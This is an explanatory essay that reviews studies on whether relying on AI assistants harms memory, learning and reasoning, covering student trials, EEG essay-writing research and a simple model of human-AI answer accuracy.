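In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on memory in *Science*. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. The researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than what it said. Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that people rely on a computer much as they might rely on a spouse, remembering where to find a fact instead of the fact itself.

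Attempts to repeat Sparrow's experiments have had mixed results. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including one from Sparrow's paper, which did not replicate. That experiment had tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, so the result doesn't settle whether people forget what they save. Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones, but only if they had reason to trust the computer to save them.

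Clark counted a notebook as part of its owner's mind only if the owner trusted it. Trusting a tool in this way also seems to make people remember less without it. Kurzweil expected this in 2013, when he told O'Keefe that the neocortex "isn't going to bother using up a lot of its capacity" on things it can get elsewhere. Forgetting phone numbers and capital cities does little harm as long as the phone works. An AI assistant can also take over reasoning, and losing practice at that could do more harm.

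### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

The best-known evidence on reasoning comes from mathematics classes in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students as they practised. Some students had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, others had a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a comparison group had no AI.

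Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the hint-giving one. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot. For example, a student who would have solved 40 of 100 practice problems alone would solve about 59 with the ordinary chatbot, but a student who would have scored 60 on the exam would score about 50 after practicing with it.

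The hint-giving chatbot avoided most of this harm. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the chatbot's users did no better on the exam than students who practised alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Scores that students earn with AI can therefore be almost useless as a measure of what they have learned.

The trial covered one subject in one country, and GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models. A better model would explain more clearly, but it would also give students more correct answers to copy.

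Much shorter use can have a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but when the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. The researchers suggest that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers.

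People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the participants probably became less willing to struggle with a problem, and that willingness might return as quickly as it faded. Liu, Christian and colleagues warn about what would happen if the effect built up over months of daily use, but their trials were too short to show whether it does.

Some evidence suggests a longer-lasting loss. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they did worse on those topics in later supervised tests. But the analysis was not an experiment, and much else changed in schools over those ten years.

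### Brain recordings of essay writers

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays while wearing an EEG cap, which the researchers used to measure how strongly activity at one point on the scalp influenced activity at another. These connections were strongest in the group with no tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier, and were the least likely to feel that the work was their own.

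Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connections were weaker in two frequency bands. The paper calls the downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt". Yet both the human teachers and an AI judge gave high scores to the essays this group wrote without ChatGPT. These scores are the most direct measure of how well the group could write without the tool, and they show no harm, though writing on topics they had already covered may have helped.

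The study was too small for conclusions this broad. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, estimate that it needed about 159 participants, three times as many as it had. They also found that the paper gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They point out that the paper counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have a less active brain. People with a search engine could quote their essays as well as people with no tools, which suggests that using an outside tool does not by itself weaken memory.

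We would also expect a labour-saving tool to reduce brain activity. A person using a calculator presumably does less mental arithmetic too, and this becomes a loss only if they later need to do it without the calculator.

### AI tutors in real courses

The University of Maryland tested an AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). The trial, published in October 2026 as *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, is the most discouraging of the large ones. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses for a term. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on the course materials, and 2,379 students took part.

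Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, a drop that would move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

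It is hard to blame the AI tutor for the students' lower performance because few of them used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access opened it even once, and about 40% of those had a single session. If only these users were harmed, each would have to have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15) to produce the gap. That would drop an average student into the bottom 1%, which is hard to believe. Differences between instructors may account for some of the gap, since there were at most 15 on each side and some mark more strictly than others. The trial shows that offering an AI tutor does not guarantee better grades, but it provides little evidence about how using one affects students.

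In Sierra Leone, students used the AI much more and gained from it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes, half of which used Gemini in two lessons a week for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, students shared a device in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had found. Gemini was in a mode that asks guiding questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution.

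Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google and Fab AI equate this to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own AI tutor, though it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests. Stronger pupils gained most. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below.

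The largest of these trials, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), also found gains. Instructors built their own AI tools, such as coaches that question students, simulated clients to interview, and practice-exam generators. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, and compared each class with its own results from earlier years. They were also the strictest about keeping AI out of exams, counting only those that students took in person under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes.

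The gain at class level could be as small as 0.02, and the instructors were volunteers who received training and technical help. After the trial began, the researchers also decided to exclude ten classes whose exams were not secure against AI use. This was sensible, because an exam doesn't measure learning if students secretly use a chatbot, but unplanned exclusions always leave some doubt.

Li and colleagues credit the gains to instructors who know their students. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Maryland instructors could also choose the materials and the teaching style. Most of them left the assistant on its default setting, which gave answers directly, and only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer. In the 19-university trial, most instructors made students attempt a problem before they saw the solution.

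Making students work alone before using AI isn't always better, though. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied briefly for an exam that paid them for good results. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook, and students who could use the tutor from the start scored higher than those who first had to read alone. Perhaps the payment gave them a reason to learn from the tutor instead of copying from it.

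| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect on exam, test or grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 | Ordinary chatbot for practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Chatbot that gave hints | About the same |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 | Optional course assistant | 0.37 SD lower |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 | Guided lessons led by teachers | 0.26 SD higher |
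| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | Tools that instructors designed | 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 | Tutor during one study session | 0.23 SD higher |

Students also have to want the help. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, over two school years. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. The gains were about the same as from Khan Academy without AI.

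### Whether the person adds anything to the AI

These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. They don't test the AI alone, so we can't know from them whether it would have done as well without a person's help, which matters for any claim that people and machines think better together.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two combined in a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options.

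In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Half the doctors used GPT-4 and half used their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

A simple model shows why a person can drag down a good AI. Suppose the AI gets a share p of its answers right. The person corrects a share c of its mistakes but also wrongly changes a share f of its correct answers. Together they score

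A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The person helps only if the mistakes they fix outnumber the correct answers they spoil. The table assumes that the person fixes half of the AI's mistakes and spoils one correct answer in 20.

| AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|
| 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 98% | 94.1% |

The person is the same in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. To help an AI that is right 98% of the time, this person would have to spoil no more than about one correct answer in 100. The person could easily manage that by accepting every answer, but would then add nothing.

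The experiments in the 2024 analysis used AI from 2023 or earlier. Models are now much stronger, and very few people could correct the models' mistakes on problems as hard as those in FrontierMath. If the pattern held, people would now get in the way on more tasks. But people may also have learned when to trust AI, which could lower f.

Recent research on tutoring leaves the question open. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors on preparation for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and found that students gained equally from both. It did not include a group taught by a human tutor working with an AI. The 19-university trial compared instructors with AI to instructors without it, but had no class taught by AI alone.

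The model also assumes that the task has a right answer and that somebody has already chosen the task. A score on a problem can't measure the contribution of the person who decided it was worth solving.

### Counting the tool as part of the person

Kurzweil would object to every test in which researchers took the AI away, because he counts the tool as part of the person. On his view, an exam without it measures only part of the student, so a lower score is to be expected.

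This is fair for facts and routine procedures, such as phone numbers and long division, because the tool is nearly always available and rarely gets them wrong. For the same reason, Kurzweil told O'Keefe that "the idea of rote learning is obsolete."

But Kurzweil also said in that interview that people still need to learn "how to solve problems". The Turkish exam tested that skill, and the students who had relied on an ordinary chatbot did worse.

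The loss of skill can also show up while people still have the tool. Bastani and colleagues point out that AI makes mistakes, so its users need the skill to check its work. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person using it wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If relying on the AI cuts the share of its mistakes the person can fix from a half to a fifth, their joint score falls from 90.5% to 87.5%, which is worse than the AI alone. A test that only scored them together would record 87.5%, which might still be counted as a success because the person alone would have scored much lower.

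The harm is probably greater for learners than for experts. An accountant who uses software for arithmetic already knows what the figures mean and can notice an absurd total, but a student who uses it instead of practicing may never learn to. Nearly all the trials above studied students, so they are better evidence about gaining a skill than about keeping one.

Counting the tool as part of the person can also hide who did the work. Two people who copy the same AI's answer get the same score, regardless of what they understand. To apply Kurzweil's rule fairly, researchers would have to let people keep the AI, include problems it gets wrong, and compare their scores with the AI's own. Goh's trial came close to this, and doctors with the chatbot scored well below the chatbot alone.
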